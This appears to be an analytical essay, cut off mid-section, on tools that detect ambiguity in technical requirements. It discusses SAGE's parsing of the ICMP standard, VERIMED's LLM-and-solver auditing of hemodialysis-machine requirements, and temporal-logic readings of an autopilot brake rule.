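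Their main test was a short standard, *Internet Control Message Protocol* (Postel, 1981). It defines ICMP messages, which computers exchange to report network problems. The ping command, which checks whether another computer can be reached, sends an "echo" message and waits for an "echo reply".

Yen and colleagues first looked at programs that 39 graduate students had written from this standard for a course. Of these, 24 answered ping correctly, one did not compile, and the other 14 contained errors, not all of which came from unclear English. Some students had trouble with the wording of the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect a damaged message. Postel defines it as a sum over "the ICMP message starting with the ICMP Type" but does not specify where the sum ends. The students chose seven different ranges, including part of the header, the header plus the data, and a fixed number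 of bytes.

### From a sentence to logical forms

The system, called SAGE, translates sentences into logical forms, which are formulas built from nested operators. "Checksum is zero" becomes @Is("checksum", @Num(0)), and SAGE turns that into a line of code that sets the checksum to 0. The process has five steps:

1. A person selects the parts of the standard that tell a programmer what to do, leaving out explanatory material such as the introduction.
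2. The parser looks up each word's grammatical category and meaning in a lexicon, then combines neighboring words and phrases in every way the grammar permits. A sentence can end up with no logical form, one or several.
3. A series of checks discards forms that make no sense and merges forms that are equivalent.
4. If one form remains, SAGE generates code from it. Otherwise, a person either rewrites the sentence or adds to the lexicon or the checks.
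5. The author of the standard tests the code and rewrites any sentence that caused a failure.

Yen and colleagues chose this kind of parser over a neural network because they wanted to keep all the valid parses of a sentence, and because no large set of protocol sentences with expert translations existed to train a network on. The parser required a good deal of manual work. They compiled a dictionary of about 400 networking terms from a textbook's index and wrote 71 more lexicon entries by hand.

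### Competing forms of one sentence

A message carries its checksum in one of its own fields, so the field needs a temporary value while the computer calculates the sum. Postel's rule is "For computing the checksum, the checksum field should be zero." The parser found four logical forms for it, which in ordinary words are roughly:

- Before computing zero, set the checksum field and the checksum to zero.
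- Before computing the checksum, set the checksum field to zero.
- Before zero, set the result of computing the checksum field and the checksum to zero.
- Before zero, set the checksum field and the result of computing the checksum to zero.

Only the second form makes sense. The others seem to come from treating the comma as "and", which joins "the checksum" to "the checksum field". SAGE's type check rejects the first form because "compute" needs the name of a function, and zero is a number. The last two also have a zero where an action should be.

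Another sentence from the standard begins "If code = 0, an identifier" and ends "may be zero". The identifier is a number that helps the sender match replies to requests, and the code is a separate field of the message. In most of the forms that the parser produced, the program tests whether the code is zero, but in one it *assigns* zero to the code. That form arises because the parser generates both "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", and because "is" and "=" in these standards can either state a condition or give a field its value. With the two halves reversed, the program would set the code to zero when the identifier is zero. Yen and colleagues point out that no human reader would make this mistake. A check on the order of arguments removes the reversed form.

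The table lists all the checks. Yen and colleagues applied each of the first four on its own and counted how many of 42 ambiguous ICMP sentences lost at least one form.

| Check | What it removes | Sentences affected |
|---|---|---|
| Type | forms with the wrong kind of item in a slot, such as a number in place of a function | 18 |
| Argument order | forms that swap parts whose order matters, such as condition and result | 7 |
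| Predicate order | forms with the wrong nesting, such as "A of (B is C)" for "(A of B) is C" | 15 |
| Distributivity | "(A is C) and (B is C)", when "(A and B) is C" is available | 5 |
| Associativity | duplicates that group the same operations differently | no count given |

Before the checks, these sentences had between 2 and 46 forms each. Afterward, four of the standard's 87 sentences and fragments still had several forms, and one had none. Yen and colleagues rewrote all five, only three of which were distinct, because the standard repeats some sentences with small changes. If the four were among the original 42 sentences with several forms, about nine in ten of those 42 were false alarms by the paper's criterion.

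Yen and colleagues developed the checks while working on this standard, so a good result there is unsurprising. But they had to add only one ordering check and eight lexicon entries for part of a second standard, IGMP, and another check and five entries for parts of a third, NTP. This suggests the checks carry over to similar texts.

### What the tests of the generated code found

A sentence can have a single logical form and still leave something out. By testing the generated code, Yen and colleagues found six more sentences to rewrite, all variants of the one about the identifier. The sentences state that the identifier and sequence number in three types of request and reply "may be zero", but not whether this applies to the computer that sends the request, the one that replies, or both. Code that got this wrong did not work with the Linux version of ping.

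The answer does appear a few lines further down in the standard. Postel writes that the echoer "returns these same values in the echo reply", and he includes a similar sentence for the other two message types. The sender therefore chooses the value and the receiver copies it. SAGE missed this because it parses each sentence separately. All six sentences are underspecified only when read without the rest of their section.

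Yen and colleagues' explanation of the correct behavior also conflicts with the standard. They write that a sender may choose a nonzero identifier and that the receiver should set it to zero in the reply. The sender could then no longer use the identifier to match replies to requests, which is its purpose. This may only be a slip in the paper, since the final code worked with ping.

After the eleven rewrites, tcpdump, a program that inspects network traffic, read all the generated messages without warnings, and the code worked with both ping and traceroute, which maps the route that messages take. Yen and colleagues contrast this with the students' errors, but the comparison gives SAGE an advantage. The students worked from the original text, while SAGE had the corrected version and could use a 1,478-line code framework that supplied functions such as the checksum calculation. The tests show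 that SAGE can turn the clarified text into working code, but they are weaker evidence that it found everything that needed clarifying.

### Real ambiguities and surplus readings

The clearest real ambiguity among the rewritten sentences is in the instructions for forming an echo reply, which end with "the type code changed to 0, and the checksum recomputed". An ICMP message has a type field and a code field, but no "type code". An echo message arrives with type 8 and code 0. Changing the type to 0 marks the answer as an echo reply, but if "type code" means the code, which is already 0, the computer sends back another echo request. It is also unclear which checksum to recompute, because the packet carrying the message has its own checksum.

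A careful reader can again find the answer, since Postel lists 0 as the type of an echo reply directly below. Yen and colleagues explain why the wording is confusing but do not print the forms that survived the checks for this sentence, so it is unclear whether the parser's readings were the ones that might mislead a person.

Only one sentence ended up with no logical form. It describes a field containing the "Address of the gateway to which traffic for the network specified in" another field should be sent. This fragment is hard to follow, but it seems to have only one meaning. SAGE parsed other fragments without a subject by inserting the name of the field. That did not work here, so its developers rewrote the sentence.

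*Why protocol specifications don't always work* (2022), Yen's summary for the blog of the internet registry APNIC, counts a sentence with zero forms as a "true ambiguity", just like one with several. But a parser can fail on a sentence that has only one reading. *Tools for Disambiguating RFCs* (Yen, Govindan and Raghavan, 2021) is more careful. It accepts that missing subjects and the parser's own limitations can produce the wrong number of forms, and warns that the raw number may not help an author fix the text. It still treats a fragment as truly ambiguous if SAGE cannot recover the missing information. That is a reasonable test of whether a program can process the text, but not of whether the text has two meanings.

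Parsing one sentence at a time can also hide a real ambiguity. BFD, a standard for detecting faults between two computers, tells the receiver to use a certain number in the packet to select a session if that number is not zero. The next sentence is "If no session is found, the packet MUST be discarded." It is unclear whether this sentence applies when the number is zero and there is no session. Yen and colleagues added "nonzero" to its condition, so it applies only when the number is not zero. They classify the problem as a limitation of the parser, which cannot connect the two sentences, but their rewrite also resolves an ambiguity about when the rule applies.

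Human readers have reported other problems in the ICMP standard. The RFC Editor's official list of corrections, *RFC Errata*, has seven entries for it, mostly typing errors and wrong labels. None concerns the sentences that Yen and colleagues print as examples of ambiguity. One entry, from 2008, concerns meaning. The introduction states that computers send no ICMP messages about ICMP messages. An echo reply is such a message, so the correction limits the rule to *error* messages. A SAGE user who followed the advice to leave out the introduction would not have given the parser this sentence. Even with the sentence included, counting forms might not have exposed the problem, because the sentence conflicts with the rest of the standard.

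### Why counting translations gives false alarms

The number of translations depends on the translator as well as the text, so it can change even when the standard is no more or less clear. Before the checks, SAGE produced 6 translations of one sentence when it treated "echo reply message" as a single phrase, and 16 when it split the phrase in two. Without noun phrase labels, it produced no translation for 54 of the 87 sentences.

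The same problem arises with human translators. Suppose four people translate the exception in the bank's disclosure rule (V for a verified caller, S for a supervisor's approval, L for a logged request):

- V ∨ (S ∧ L)
- (S ∧ L) ∨ V
- (V ∨ S) ∧ L
- V ∧ (S ∨ L)

The first two are equivalent, so there are at most three readings. The last is a mistake that swaps "and" and "or". A solver would still report it as different from the others, and only someone who understands the sentence can rule it out. Similarly, when a language model's repeated translations disagree, the cause may be the model's errors rather than ambiguity in the sentence.

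SAGE's checks do part of this work automatically, but they can also remove readings that people actually have. The distributivity check always keeps "(A and B) is C" over "A is C and B is C", even though Yen and colleagues acknowledge that both versions are generally correct. The bank policy "Ana and Ben may approve refunds of up to $500" could mean that either of them may approve a refund alone, or that they have to do it together. Always selecting one version would hide the fact that the bank needs to decide between them.

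A sentence can also be ambiguous when the parser's output reduces to a single form. Students had interpreted the sentence about the range of the checksum in seven ways, but the parser gave it only two forms. These differed only in how they grouped the operations, so the associativity check merged them. Neither form specified where the sum should end. The framework supplied the calculation, so whoever wrote that code had presumably already chosen the endpoint.

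Nobody compared SAGE's results with an independent list of the ambiguities in the standard, so its rates of false alarms and missed ambiguities are unknown. Counting forms may still help to choose which sentences to show a person. SAGE keeps the forms that survive the checks so that a standard's author can see how they differ, but the author would have to read them in SAGE's notation. Yen, Govindan and Raghavan concede that the average author or editor of an internet standard could not use the system.

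## Medical-device requirements translated several times over

A language model can translate requirements into logic without the hand-built lexicon that SAGE needed, but each request produces a single formula, which doesn't show whether the requirement has other readings. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a system that has a model translate the same requirement several times and uses a solver to check whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, VERIMED treats the difference as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous.

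Hall and Eiers tested VERIMED on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood through a filter when the kidneys have failed. They drew the requirements from Mashkoor's *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study*, which describes such a machine in ordinary prose as an exercise for researchers in formal methods. The case study also explains how a treatment proceeds, so a reader can compare VERIMED's output with what the machine is supposed to do.

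ClarifyGPT, an earlier system for generating code, also used disagreement this way. It flags a requirement as ambiguous if the programs that a model writes from it behave differently on test inputs, as Jia, Morris and colleagues explain in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025). A solver can be more thorough because it checks every value a number can take, including endpoints that tests might skip.

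### Two checks for each pair

VERIMED gives the model a fixed list of 85 variables, such as whether an alarm is active or how much fluid the machine has infused. Without a shared list, two translations could use different names for the same quantity, and the solver could not match them. A separate set of formulas, C, encodes background facts, for example that flow rates are never negative.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates each requirement five times from scratch. It sees the variables and that one requirement, but not the rest of the document. Hall and Eiers use a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's output vary more, so that less likely readings have a chance to appear. Five translations make ten pairs. For each pair A and B, the solver tests the two halves of the disagreement formula separately, with C added:

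- C ∧ A ∧ ¬B. Is there a possible situation that A allows and B rules out?
- C ∧ B ∧ ¬A. Is there a possible situation that B allows and A rules out?

If either answer is yes, VERIMED gives the model the distinguishing situation the solver found. The model then rewrites the requirement and translates the new version five times. This repeats until all five translations agree, and a user reviews the wording only after that.

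### Readings that differ at an endpoint

On the other side of the filter from the blood is the dialyzing fluid, or dialysate, which carries away waste. One requirement says that its temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C". Hall and Eiers illustrate their method with three translations, where T is the temperature:

| Translation | 33°C | 36°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
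| 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 33 < T ≤ 40 | ruled out | allowed | allowed |

If A is the first translation and B is the second, no temperature satisfies A and violates B, so the first check finds nothing. The second check succeeds only at 33°C and 40°C, and the solver can return either. Running the checks separately therefore shows both that the translations differ and that A is stricter. *Safe Autoformalization (2026)* makes more use of this kind of ordering by searching a pool of a model's formalizations for the extreme ones.

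In the experiment itself, the temperature requirement produced two distinct formulas, and the model resolved the difference by adding the word "inclusive".

Endpoints matter more where two rules meet. The machine checks the blood for air bubbles on its way back to the patient, and the amount of air it tolerates depends on the flow. One rule sets the limit at 0.2 mL for a flow "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets it at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The limit at exactly 200 mL/min depends on how the translator reads both ranges:

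| First range includes 200 | Second range includes 200 | Limit at 200 mL/min |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL |
| yes | no | 0.2 mL |
| no | yes | 0.3 mL |
| no | no | none |

The first row is a contradiction, but an ordinary consistency check like VERIMED's would miss it. That check tests whether any situation satisfies all the requirements at once, and the two rules pass because a machine with a flow of 100 mL/min satisfies both. Together they imply that the flow is never exactly 200 mL/min, which nobody intended. Comparing several translations of each rule reveals the problem, because the translations disagree at 200 mL/min.

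The model's rewrites put 200 mL/min in the first range, so the stricter limit of 0.2 mL applies. Mashkoor probably meant this, because his third rule covers flows "greater than 400 mL/min", which leaves 400 in the range below it, just as the rewrites do with 200.

Convention can also settle whether a range includes its endpoints. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. In two standard collections of questions with reference answers, "between" included both endpoints in 254 of 255 cases. If readers of a requirement share such a convention, a model that sometimes excludes the endpoints is making an error, not revealing an ambiguity.

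### The twelve flagged requirements

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%) before rewriting and none afterward. Hall and Eiers report that the mean number of distinct formulas per requirement fell from 1.59 to 1.00.

The first of these means can't be right if each requirement had five translations, because five translations can produce at most five distinct formulas. The mean depends on a table that lists 14 for one requirement and six each for two others. Capping those three counts at five lowers the mean to 1.42.

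One possible explanation is that the model sometimes wrote several formulas in one translation, and VERIMED compared them separately. The prompt uses the plural "statements", which would allow this. A requirement of the form "if P, then Q and R" is equivalent to "if P, then Q" and "if P, then R" together, but not to either alone. Comparing these parts separately would make a clear requirement look ambiguous.

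Hall and Eiers don't describe doing this, though some of the rewrites fit the explanation. Under one flagged requirement, when the conductivity of the dialyzing fluid (DF) leaves its permitted range, the machine goes into bypass, a safety mode in which the fluid no longer passes through the filter, and the filter "is separated from the DF flow". The rewrite specifies that both consequences "are required together under this single trigger condition". Few people would have read either one as optional in the original, so this flag may well be a false alarm.

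Even without a counting problem, some flags may reflect the model's own errors, because measures of a model's uncertainty mix ambiguity with gaps in its knowledge (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). Hall and Eiers did not ask people which of the 64 requirements were ambiguous, so their results don't show how many of the 12 flags were correct or how many ambiguities VERIMED missed.

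Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, asked models directly whether software requirements were ambiguous, using requirements they had deliberately made ambiguous. The models caught many of the ambiguities, but they flagged too many requirements overall and often failed to locate the source of the ambiguity. VERIMED's distinguishing situations at least give a reviewer something specific to check.

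### Stable wording and intended meaning

After the rewriting, all five translations of every requirement agreed, which shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 now translates the wording consistently. But the model chose that wording without consulting the author, so it may not express what the author meant. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a formalization matches the requirement's intent. Mashkoor's description allows a partial check, and several of the rewrites conflict with that description.

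The original requirement for the anticoagulant pump, which delivers a drug that stops blood from clotting, specifies "the set rate or set volume". The rewrite requires "exactly the set rate". In Mashkoor's description, the user can set a continuous rate and also give a single extra dose by volume. The rewrite removes the ambiguity of "or" by dropping the volume option.

Another requirement states that the arterial and venous connectors "are connected to the patient simultaneously". The rewrite allows one to be connected if and only if the other is. But in Mashkoor's procedure, the arterial connector is attached first, the pump fills the tubing with blood, and then the venous connector is attached. The rewritten rule would forbid the normal stage of treatment in which only the arterial connector is attached. The original wording also fits this procedure poorly, which is a good reason to ask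 its author what "simultaneously" was supposed to mean.

The rewritten rule on bypass and temperature also contains limits that the author should have chosen. The original rule, from Mashkoor's general description of the machine, says that bypass occurs when the temperature "goes beyond permissible limits", without giving the limits. The model supplied 33°C and 40°C, which are the lowest and highest temperatures that a user can *set*. But Mashkoor's safety rule for disconnecting the filter from the fluid during treatment uses a maximum of 41°C. At 40.5°C, the rewritten rule requires the machine to disconnect the filter, while the safety rule does not.

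A fourth rewrite adds a requirement that VERIMED can't check. When the machine returns blood to the patient at the end of treatment, the pump "stops automatically after 400 mL". The rewrite adds that the pump "remains stopped", although Mashkoor allows the user to repeat the procedure for another 400 mL. VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they can't distinguish a pump that stops from one that stays stopped, which Hall and Eiers list as a limitation. The solver can confirm that the translations agree, but all of them omit the added requirement.

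Xu and colleagues measured a similar loss in database requests. After choosing one reading of an ambiguous request, they either had a model rewrite the request or kept the original and added a clause stating the choice. With the added clause, models produced correct queries for 80.7% of the readings, and rewriting lowered that by 8.5 percentage points. In only 12% of the failures caused by rewriting had the rewrite lost the chosen reading. Usually it had lost another part of the request, such as a formula. This suggests that VERIMED's safest rewrites are those that change very little, like the one that added "inclusive".

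The author's examples can provide another safeguard. Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, which rewrites programming requirements so that the resulting programs agree with the examples in the text. It changed about 24% of the requirements in two collections, and the rate at which models wrote correct programs for those requirements rose by about a third. VERIMED has no examples from the author to constrain its rewrites. Its solver produces cases that an author could decide, such as whether the machine should accept a setting of exactly 40°C, but the model, not the author, uses them to choose the new wording.

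VERIMED's other tests also measure whether translations are consistent more than whether they capture the intended meaning. Hall and Eiers had the model translate the whole set of formulas back into prose and then into formulas again, and all 64 results were equivalent to the originals. No author read the prose in between, so a misreading could persist through both translations.

In another test, the model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do, and VERIMED checked the answers against the formulas. When VERIMED rejected an answer and identified only the violated requirements, the model eventually got 80.0% right. Adding a concrete situation that exposed the error raised this to 98.5%. However, an answer counted as correct if the formulas supported it, even if those formulas didn't express what Mashkoor meant.

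### When the translations agree on one reading

VERIMED can miss an ambiguity if all five translations happen to agree. Suppose a requirement has two readings, and each translation uses the less common one with probability *p*. The probability that all five agree is (1 − *p*)⁵ + *p*⁵, which is about 6% if *p* is 50% and 59% if *p* is 10%.

Two of the hemodialysis requirements may illustrate this. One is that the fluid's temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C", and the other is that its conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". Both leave unclear whether the endpoints are included, but VERIMED flagged only the temperature requirement. Either that flag was a false alarm or VERIMED missed the same ambiguity in the conductivity requirement.

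More translations would help expose a reading that the model rarely chooses, but not one it never chooses. In a case from Jia and colleagues, a program has to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or keeping the first. An example in the requirement showed that every copy should be deleted, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first. *Too Consistent to Detect (2025)* calls this a self-consistent error, in which a model gives equivalent wrong answers every time. Translations from another developer's model might expose the missed reading, unless that model misses it too.

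Xu and colleagues found that newer models also tend to repeat one reading. They took 55 database requests, each with two known readings, and sampled five queries per request from each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. No model produced both readings for more than 14 requests. When they asked Sonnet to state its assumptions and give queries for any alternative readings in a single response, it produced both readings for 34 requests. Database requests differ from safety requirements, so VERIMED's miss rate could be quite different. But a model may be able to produce a second reading when asked, even if that reading rarely appears in repeated samples.

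A more serious misreading of the hemodialysis requirements may have gone unflagged. The machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a lower limit. Another requirement states that the distance between this limit and the actual pressure "is always at least 22.5 mmHg". The formal version treats this as true of the pressure at every moment, so the pressure can never fall below the limit and the alarm rule never applies.

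Mashkoor's description suggests a different meaning, in which the minimum distance of 22.5 mmHg restricts how the machine adjusts the limit. During treatment, the machine moves the limit closer to the actual pressure by up to 2.5 mmHg every five minutes. The minimum distance can't prevent a sudden drop in the patient's pressure, which is presumably why the machine needs the alarm.

The requirement about the minimum distance is not among the 12 that VERIMED flagged, so its five translations must have agreed. A separate redundancy check, which tests whether the other requirements already guarantee a given one, exposed the problem by marking the alarm rule as redundant. Hall and Eiers advise engineers to review the requirements involved when they get such a result. Deleting the "redundant" rule instead would remove the low-pressure alarm.

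## An autopilot requirement shown back to its author in several readings

VERIMED's model reworded each flagged requirement before any engineer saw it. In a 2026 workshop proposal, Kang, Procter, Fortes and She let the requirement's author choose instead. A language model writes several candidate formulas for one requirement and translates each back into prose. The author then picks the versions that fit, without seeing the formulas.

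The proposal rests on one example and has no user study. The call for papers, *International Workshop on Formal Requirements Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Gopinath, 2026), asked for extended abstracts of two to four pages and planned no formal proceedings. The example shows how such an exchange could go. It can't show whether engineers would pick the right reading. The requirement is:

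> If the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot mode.

### Always, next, eventually and until

The bank's rule could be checked against a single situation, but this requirement is about what happens over time. Temporal logic evaluates a formula on a *trace*, a sequence of moments that continues forever. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Written | True at a given moment if |
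|---|---|---|
| always | □x | x holds now and at every later moment |
| next | ○x | x holds at the next moment |
| eventually | ♢x | x holds now or at some later moment |
| until | x U y | y holds now or later, and x holds at every moment before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first moment, so a formula without any of these operators restricts only that moment. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested this point with a panel of colored lights. The formula "Red" is false for a trace in which the red light comes on at the second moment and stays on forever.

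"Until" is the operator most likely to cause trouble here. In logic, x U y is true only if y eventually happens. If a sign reads "closed until further notice" and no notice ever comes, most people would call the sign accurate, but the corresponding formula is false.

### Four readings and three traces

Let E stand for "the brake is engaged" and A for "the autopilot is on". The requirement has at least these four readings:

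- While: □(E → ¬A). The autopilot is off at every moment when the brake is engaged.
- Next: □(E → ○¬A). The autopilot is off one moment after any moment when the brake is engaged.
- Until: □(E → (¬A U ¬E)). Once the brake is engaged, the autopilot is off until the brake is released.
- For good: □(E → □¬A). Once the brake is engaged, the autopilot never comes on again.

Kang and colleagues' first round of candidates included the "while" and "until" readings, and the "for good" reading came up in the second.

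Three short traces are enough to tell all four apart. Each has five moments, and the last one repeats forever.

| | Released, autopilot returns | Never released | Autopilot reacts late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | off, on, on, off, off | off, on, on, on, on | off, on, on, off, off |
| Autopilot | on, off, off, off, on | on, off, off, off, off | on, on, off, off, off |
| While | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
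| Next | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Until | satisfied | violated | violated |
| For good | violated | satisfied | violated |

The third trace matters in practice because no real system reacts in zero time. An engineer who wants to allow a short delay can't use the "while" formula unchanged, even though its prose version ("the autopilot is off whenever the brake is engaged") sounds like a harmless restatement of the requirement.

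The word "engages" is also ambiguous. It can mean the brief act of pulling the lever or the state that follows. The formulas above treat E as the state. If E is true only while the pilot is pulling the lever, the "while" formula lets the autopilot come back on a moment later with the brake still engaged. A back-translation that reuses "engages" would return the same ambiguity to the author.

### When none of the readings fits

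In Kang and colleagues' example, the author replies that none of the first candidates fits. The reply reveals that the requirement doesn't specify when the autopilot may come back on. The "while" and "until" formulas both allow it to come back on as soon as the brake is released, without any action by the pilot, which the original sentence neither permits nor forbids.

The "for good" reading closes the gap, but one touch of the brake would disable the autopilot forever, because the rule never stops applying. An author might prefer something in between, for instance that the autopilot stays off until the pilot has both released the brake and switched the autopilot back on by hand. A formula for that reading needs a third letter to represent the pilot switching the autopilot on, because E and A alone can't express it.

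This matters for systems that fix the vocabulary in advance, as VERIMED does. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators propose formulas for the same description using a shared library of basic statements, and discards any formula that goes outside it. If the library has no statement about the pilot switching the autopilot on, adding more generators won't produce the missing reading. The author can then report that something is missing only if there is an option to reject the whole list.

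### Candidates that differ less than they seem to

The analysis in this subsection is an independent check of the formulas, not part of Kang and colleagues' proposal. It shows that one candidate nearly duplicates another and one is longer than necessary.

The first concerns "while" and "until". Suppose a trace satisfies the "until" formula. Whenever the brake is engaged, the autopilot must be off at that moment, so the trace also satisfies the "while" formula. In addition, a moment must come when the brake is released, because "until" promises one. Conversely, if the autopilot is off whenever the brake is engaged, and every engagement ends, then the autopilot stays off through each engagement and the "until" formula holds. So:

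□(E → (¬A U ¬E)) is equivalent to □(E → ¬A) ∧ □♢¬E

The last part, □♢¬E, means that at every moment, the brake is off then or will be off later. The written requirement doesn't assume this, and the condition restricts the pilot rather than the system. In the second trace above, the autopilot switches off promptly and stays off, but the "until" formula still fails because the pilot never releases the brake. *NeuroSTAR*'s version of temporal logic describes recordings of finite length, and the formula would fail for any recording that ends with the brake on.

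Many logicians also use a *weak* until, which drops the promise and makes the third formula equivalent to the first. An author will probably read "the autopilot is off whenever the brake is engaged" and "once the brake is engaged, the autopilot is off until it is released" as meaning the same thing. That reading is correct under the weak version, but under the standard version the author would have to notice a promise that ordinary English doesn't reliably convey.

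The other case is a formula from the second round:

♢E → □(E → □¬A)

The formula means that if the pilot ever engages the brake, the autopilot stays off for good from each engagement onward. The opening condition is redundant, because the formula is equivalent to □(E → □¬A) without it. If the brake is never engaged, both formulas are true, since there is no engagement for them to apply to. If the brake is engaged at some point, the condition is met and only □(E → □¬A) is left. An author shown both formulas would therefore be choosing between two wordings of one rule, and would contradict themselves without knowing it if they accepted one and rejected the other.

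A program that searches for a trace that distinguishes two readings can catch both problems before the author sees the list. For the second-round pair, no such trace exists, so one of the two can be dropped. For "while" and "until", the program would return a trace in which the brake is never released. The prose for the "until" reading could then state the assumption explicitly, or the author could decide that case. *NeuroSTAR* compares formulas by turning each one into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace moment by moment and accepts or rejects it. Two formulas are equivalent if their automata accept the same traces.

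*Safe Autoformalization* builds this check into the first step, grouping equivalent candidates and treating each group as one. It then uses a solver to find which candidates are stricter than others, and a language model to judge which of them the original sentence supports. It outputs whatever remains unsettled as a separate formula. In one example, the rule is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", and the setting demands two independent layers of protection. The candidates included two possible second layers, a signed token and a list of approved network addresses. The leftover formula described services that had the first layer but didn't apply either of these to every request. This raises a useful question for the rule's author, which is whether the second layer has to be one of those two or could be something else.

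In the brake example, likewise, the "for good" reading is stricter than the "while" reading. The traces that satisfy only "while" are those in which the autopilot turns off when the brake is pressed and later turns back on. Comparing the two formulas would have raised the question of when the autopilot may turn back on, provided both were among the candidates.

The number of times a model repeats a reading is a poor guide to whether the author meant it, so automatically picking the largest group of equivalent formulas can be unsafe. *Safe Autoformalization* found that in five of 20 cloud security cases that experts had judged, this rule chose a formula that would let through something the author meant to forbid.

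### Restated readings, highlighted words and example traces

Kang and colleagues restate the readings of a requirement for the person who wrote it, and others take a similar approach. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) pairs a formula with an explanation for developers who don't know formal methods, so they can check which interpretation the model used. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have a model first put the requirement into structured natural language to make the formula easier to validate.

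Some evidence supports keeping authors away from the formulas. Greenman and colleagues studied students and researchers who had learned temporal logic, and found that they made the most errors when translating English into formulas. They also made errors when translating formulas into English and when judging whether a trace satisfied a formula. The project began after two members of the team attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

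But English alone may not be enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a specification would guarantee that a robot team won a game of capture the flag. Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and earned a bonus for correct answers. On average they were right 45% of the time, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

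Participants did lean toward "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. An author who sees a single back-translation may well lean toward approving it too. Offering several conflicting readings should make automatic approval harder, though nobody seems to have tested this with requirements. Recognizing one's own intention in a fluent sentence is probably easier than the task in Siu and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to work out what a symbol-by-symbol English rendering implied in a game.

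A second kind of display highlights the words in the requirement that produced each part of the formula. In the brake example, "engages the manual brake" would match E and "disable the autopilot mode" would match ¬A. This helps when the model has attached a word to the wrong part of a sentence, or when part of a formula has no source in the text, like the guarantee that the brake will be released. It is less useful for finding gaps, since the requirement has no words about the autopilot's return.

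Example traces are better at that. An author who sees the brake released at the fourth moment and the autopilot on at the fifth only has to decide whether this is acceptable. But each trace tests only one difference, so an author who has approved three traces still hasn't seen the general rule. A sensible display might show the restated readings side by side, each with a trace that gets a different verdict under the others. The table above already contains what such a display would need for the brake requirement.

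### Several labeled answers in one response

The proposal also requires a model that can list the readings. The best recent evidence comes from outside requirements engineering. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to answer an ambiguous request with up to five answers at once, each labeled with its interpretation. In the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget can apply to both genres or only to thrillers, which is the same bracketing problem as in the bank's disclosure rule. The model writes a separate database query for each reading.

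The training rewarded the model for covering all the known answers to ambiguous requests and penalized extra answers to clear ones. After training, the model found every known reading for 74.1% of 131 ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from March 2026, reached 16.0% at its highest reasoning setting with the same instructions but no such training. Part of this gap reflects practice on the same kind of request. On a second collection, which the small model had not trained on, it found every reading for 49.1% of the requests, compared with 38.2% for a large model without this training. Xu and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggests that newer models may also do better when asked.

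Asking for the readings together seems to help. When Saparina and Lapata instead took ten separate answers from the untrained small model, the answers never covered every reading of an ambiguous database request. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding on repeated sampling and suggests that a tool like Kang and colleagues' should request its candidates in one response.

Redundant readings appeared here too, as four of the model's five interpretations of the film request had the same logical meaning. Saparina and Lapata suggest filtering out such duplicates by running the queries and comparing the results, but this can also remove readings that differ in meaning. In a database where every horror film has a budget of 20 million, the two real readings return the same films. A solver that checks every possible database, or every possible trace, would distinguish them.

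Three annotators judged whether each label fitted the answer below it, and about 92% of their judgments on the database requests were positive. They judged only the match between label and answer, so a reading that no user would intend could still pass. The remaining 8% would be a particular concern for Kang and colleagues' scheme, where the author sees the label but never the formula. If the two don't match, the system enforces a rule the author didn't approve. VERIMED's test of translating the prose back into a formula could catch some of these mismatches, unless the model makes the same mistake in both directions.

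Saparina and Lapata also compared labeled answers with asking the user an open question, an approach others have developed for requirements. With a language model simulating the users, open questions recovered every reading for at most 63.4% of the ambiguous database requests, compared with 74.1% for labeled answers. They did not test which format real users prefer. They suggest combining the two by offering a list of readings and allowing a free reply when none of them is right. Whoever wrote the brake requirement would have needed the free reply to explain when the autopilot may come back on.

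## Questions put to the author of a requirement

An author who receives a list of readings has to work out how they differ, whereas a question can focus on a single difference. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin et al., 2026) describes a system that questions the user about a requirement until it finds nothing more to clear up, then writes the formula.

ClarifySTL uses signal temporal logic, which engineers apply to machines such as automatic gearboxes and self-driving cars. This logic adds measured quantities and time limits to the temporal logic of the brake example. A condition can be a comparison such as x > 0.2. The operator □[0,30] means "at every moment in the next 30 seconds", and ♢[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds".

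### One requirement, two questions

In the paper's example, if the signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, a second signal, x₂, "will decrease for the next 30 seconds".

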